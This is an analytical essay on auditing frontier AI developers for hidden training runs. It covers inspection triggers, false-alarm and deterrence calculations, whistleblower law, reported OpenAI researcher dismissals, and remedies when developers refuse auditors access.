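Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an automatic trigger, an anomaly in monitoring data. With this trigger, nobody has to make an accusation, and developers can agree to the rule before they know whom it will affect. It usually fails by raising a false alarm at an honest company, but a dishonest company that knows the threshold can also stay just below it. A strict threshold could also become lax by the next year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change so much every 6 to 24 months that inspection rules would need continual revision.

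An insider can explain what a computing job is for, which power readings can't show. An engineer may know that the "small experiments" in a log are one large training run, or that a single customer has a version of the model without safeguards. Insiders can therefore reveal omissions too small for compute accounting to detect. When this source fails, it is usually because insiders keep quiet. Some who do speak will be mistaken or have a grudge, so their reports need checking too.

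Random selection needs no evidence, so a developer can't prevent a visit by hiding evidence. It also protects informants. If inspectors came only after tips, managers would know after every visit that someone had talked. But random visits usually miss rare violations. If 2 of 1,000 sites are hiding something and inspectors visit 50 at random, they have only about a 10% chance of visiting at least one of the two. Someone other than the developer also has to supply the list of sites that inspectors choose from.

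The triggers fail in different ways, so there is a good case for using all of them, with random visits as a small fixed share. The law can also require fairly little evidence, as in Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which lets the AI Office evaluate a model without first proving a violation.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 computing sites, 2 of which are hiding something. The screening detects 90% of hidden activity and raises a false alarm at 1% of honest sites. The expected number of alarms is

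(2 × 0.9) + (998 × 0.01) ≈ 11.8.

Only 1.8 of these alarms, or about 15%, are real. If inspectors searched a building after every alarm, they would search about ten honest sites to find two dishonest ones. With monthly checks and independent errors, about 113 honest sites would have at least one false alarm within a year.

A 15% chance of a violation justifies asking questions but is a weak reason for an intrusive search. The auditor could first request the relevant job logs and compare them with a supplier's invoices. Suppose this inquiry clears 90% of the honest sites and mistakenly clears 10% of the dishonest ones. On average, 1.0 honest site and 1.6 dishonest ones remain, so about 62% of the remaining alarms are real. Inspectors make fewer than three visits instead of 12, but the overall chance of detecting a violation falls from 90% to 81%.

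An inquiry also warns a guilty developer. The auditor should therefore secure the evidence before asking about it, for example by keeping daily copies of the logs and getting records from suppliers. If the evidence could disappear within hours, skipping the inquiry may be better, as the IAEA can do when a delay would defeat the purpose of a visit.

An alarm is also more likely to be real when violations are more common. If 20 of the 1,000 sites were hiding something, the same screening would produce 18 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so 65% of the alarms would be real. An auditor can therefore reasonably move faster against a company that has deliberately omitted something before.

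### How much detection is enough to deter

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to make cheating a bad bet. In a simple inspection game, a developer that cheats gains G if nobody notices and loses L if the inspector catches it. If the chance of detection is p, the developer's expected return from cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL.

This reaches zero when p = G/(G + L), and above that point cheating brings an expected loss. With G = 10 and L = 90, the threshold is a 10% chance of detection. With L = 10, it rises to 50%.

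The chance of detection depends on how often inspectors visit and how often a visit finds what is there. If a visit exposes a hidden training run half the time, inspectors can reach a 10% chance of detection by visiting one site in five, but they would have to visit every site to reach 50%. A weak penalty deters only if detection is likely, so it requires many more visits.

Long violations are easier to deter than short ones. A hidden cluster with a 20% chance of detection each year has a 49% chance of being caught over three years of operation (1 − 0.8^3). A five-week training run may end before an inspector's next visit, so deterring it depends more on records that remain after it ends.

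The game also shows why inspectors need to commit to visits in advance. If inspections deter everyone, they find nothing and look like a waste of money. A government might then cut them, and cheating would become worthwhile again. A legal minimum, like the EU's rule of one unannounced visit to each device maker every five years, protects inspectors from this pressure.

Nobody knows G or L precisely. A developer that believes a secret model would put it permanently ahead of its rivals might value G at 90 and L at 10. Even an 89% chance of detection would not deter that developer. Deterrence also does not prevent honest mistakes.

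### What staff can add

Staff sometimes know about a problem long before outsiders do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October 2026. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to keep releases on schedule. If this account is right, an auditor who could speak freely with staff might have learned of the weakness before the attack.

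Fear can greatly reduce the value of this source. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden training run and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 92% (1 − 0.95^50). If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 40%. Colleagues influence each other, so the true figures would differ, but a modest change in each person's willingness to report could still matter a lot.

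Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that such law did not help the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed a public letter in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

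California's SB 53 goes further by protecting some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. But it covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed this group. An engineer who maintains a data centre could easily know about an unlisted cluster but not be covered. The law also protects only reports to public authorities and certain people inside the company, so a report to an outside auditor such as METR does not qualify.

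The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal AI law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In the EU, the general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

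All of these laws work less well when the problem is an incomplete list of training runs. If a developer has no legal duty to declare a run, leaving it out is not a violation, and an employee who reports the omission may have to argue that the run was dangerous. A legal duty to declare runs would make omissions much easier for staff to report.

Brundage and colleagues suggest paying people who report unaccounted compute, as part of their highest assurance level. If the reward were 10% to 30% of the penalty, as in American securities law, matching the $2 million Kokotajlo risked would take a penalty of about $7 million to $20 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the same shares would yield at most $300,000 per violation.

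Large rewards would attract some mistaken claims, especially since even honest developers' compute accounts seldom balance exactly. Paying only for confirmed omissions would help. Staff also need to know what the company declared, because an engineer can't tell that a cluster is missing from a list they have never seen. A developer could easily fix this by showing its declaration, without project details, to all employees with access to its computing systems.

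### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the attack, and Jasmine Wang had campaigned for slower AI development.

The dismissals followed a leak investigation, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. A news site had published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research.

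OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust".

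All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says a manager told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she immediately reported a sensitive message she had opened by mistake. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

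The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, possibly for legal reasons. The researchers have given more specific accounts, but they have their own reputations to defend. None of them has said they were reporting an undeclared model or training run, so this is not a clear case of retaliation for that kind of whistleblowing.

The dismissals could still discourage such reports, whatever the real reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. In a letter to OpenAI quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked the company to clarify how employees may work with external safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's main recommendations, which included keeping dialogue with outside researchers open.

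The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo in November do not give employees a confidential channel to the auditor. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer worried about an unlisted model therefore could not discuss it with Apollo without the employer knowing. Anthropic told its employees this autumn to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. This more open default gives an auditor a better chance of hearing about an omission.

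### When the developer says no

A refusal is evidence, but not proof, that a developer is hiding something. Take the 15% chance that an alarm is real, and suppose that 60% of guilty developers would refuse a follow-up visit and 10% of innocent ones would. After a refusal, the chance of a violation rises to

(0.15 × 0.6) / (0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1) ≈ 51%.

A developer that has done nothing wrong might refuse access to protect a customer's data. The auditor should first see whether the developer can answer the question another way, as the Additional Protocol requires states to try to do, and treat the request as refused only if that fails.

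| Response | Can a private auditor impose it alone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified or withdrawn audit opinion | Yes | Costs the developer little if nobody requires a clean opinion |
| Public notice of the refusal | Only if the contract allows it | The developer can dispute what happened |
| Order to give access | No, this takes a regulator or court | Appeals take time, and evidence can disappear |
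| Fine | No | A rich developer may treat it as a business expense |
| Loss of market access | No | It also hurts customers, so governments may hesitate |

A qualified opinion is a favourable conclusion with a stated exception. If the missing access is too important for that, a financial auditor can issue a disclaimer, stating that it could not reach an opinion. An AI auditor can do the same, or withdraw an earlier opinion, without anyone's permission, but may need the developer's consent to publish the reasons.

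A financial auditor's power to withhold a clean opinion or resign is effective largely because the law backs it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor could not do all the necessary work, and the company must disclose an auditor's resignation within four business days. No comparable rule applies to AI developers, so a developer can lose its auditor and keep selling its models.

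A developer can also look for a more lenient auditor. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms and a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. A developer that refused access could then no longer cite last year's clean report.

Apollo Research has an unusually strong right to give public notice, because it can explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. Apollo was soon in a public dispute over access. In early December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and had interpreted the whole scope of the work as part of one model's training, according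 to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access, that talks were continuing and that Apollo could ask for more.

Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders could not judge the complaint. A notice would be more useful if it gave the date of each request, the kind of record the auditor wanted and the developer's reason for refusing. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would be equivalent to a disclaimer in a financial audit, and it would test whether OpenAI's customers care.

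Only a public authority can impose the remaining consequences. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of global turnover, including for refusing an evaluation. In the United States, no federal law requires developers to admit a safety auditor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November to add audits of AI that helps build new models.

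The inspection game can be used to estimate roughly how large penalties need to be. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $50 billion and expects to gain $10 billion from a hidden model. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, so inspectors would need an 87% chance of detecting the model to deter the developer. If the developer also stood to lose $10 billion of sales in a closed market, a 47% chance would be enough.

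Governments can also cut off supplies. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for, on a list that restricts American exports to it. For a company that needs new chips, such a restriction could do more harm than a fine. But a severe penalty deters only if companies believe a government will use it. If a regulator would impose a loss of 90 only one time in nine, that loss counts as 10 in the calculation, and the necessary chance of detection rises from 10% to 50%.

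A developer must also lose at least as much by refusing as by being caught. If it would lose 90 for a violation but only 10 for a refusal, a guilty developer will refuse. If it can also keep its gain of 10 after refusing, the loss only cancels the gain, and even the certainty of inspection barely deters it.

A private auditor can't impose a loss of that size, but the law could let it start the process. For example, the law could require a regulator to respond within ten days whenever an accredited auditor reports an unresolved refusal, and require the developer to preserve its logs in the meantime. The developer then couldn't stop the process by ending the auditor's contract, even if the auditor had no power to compel access itself.
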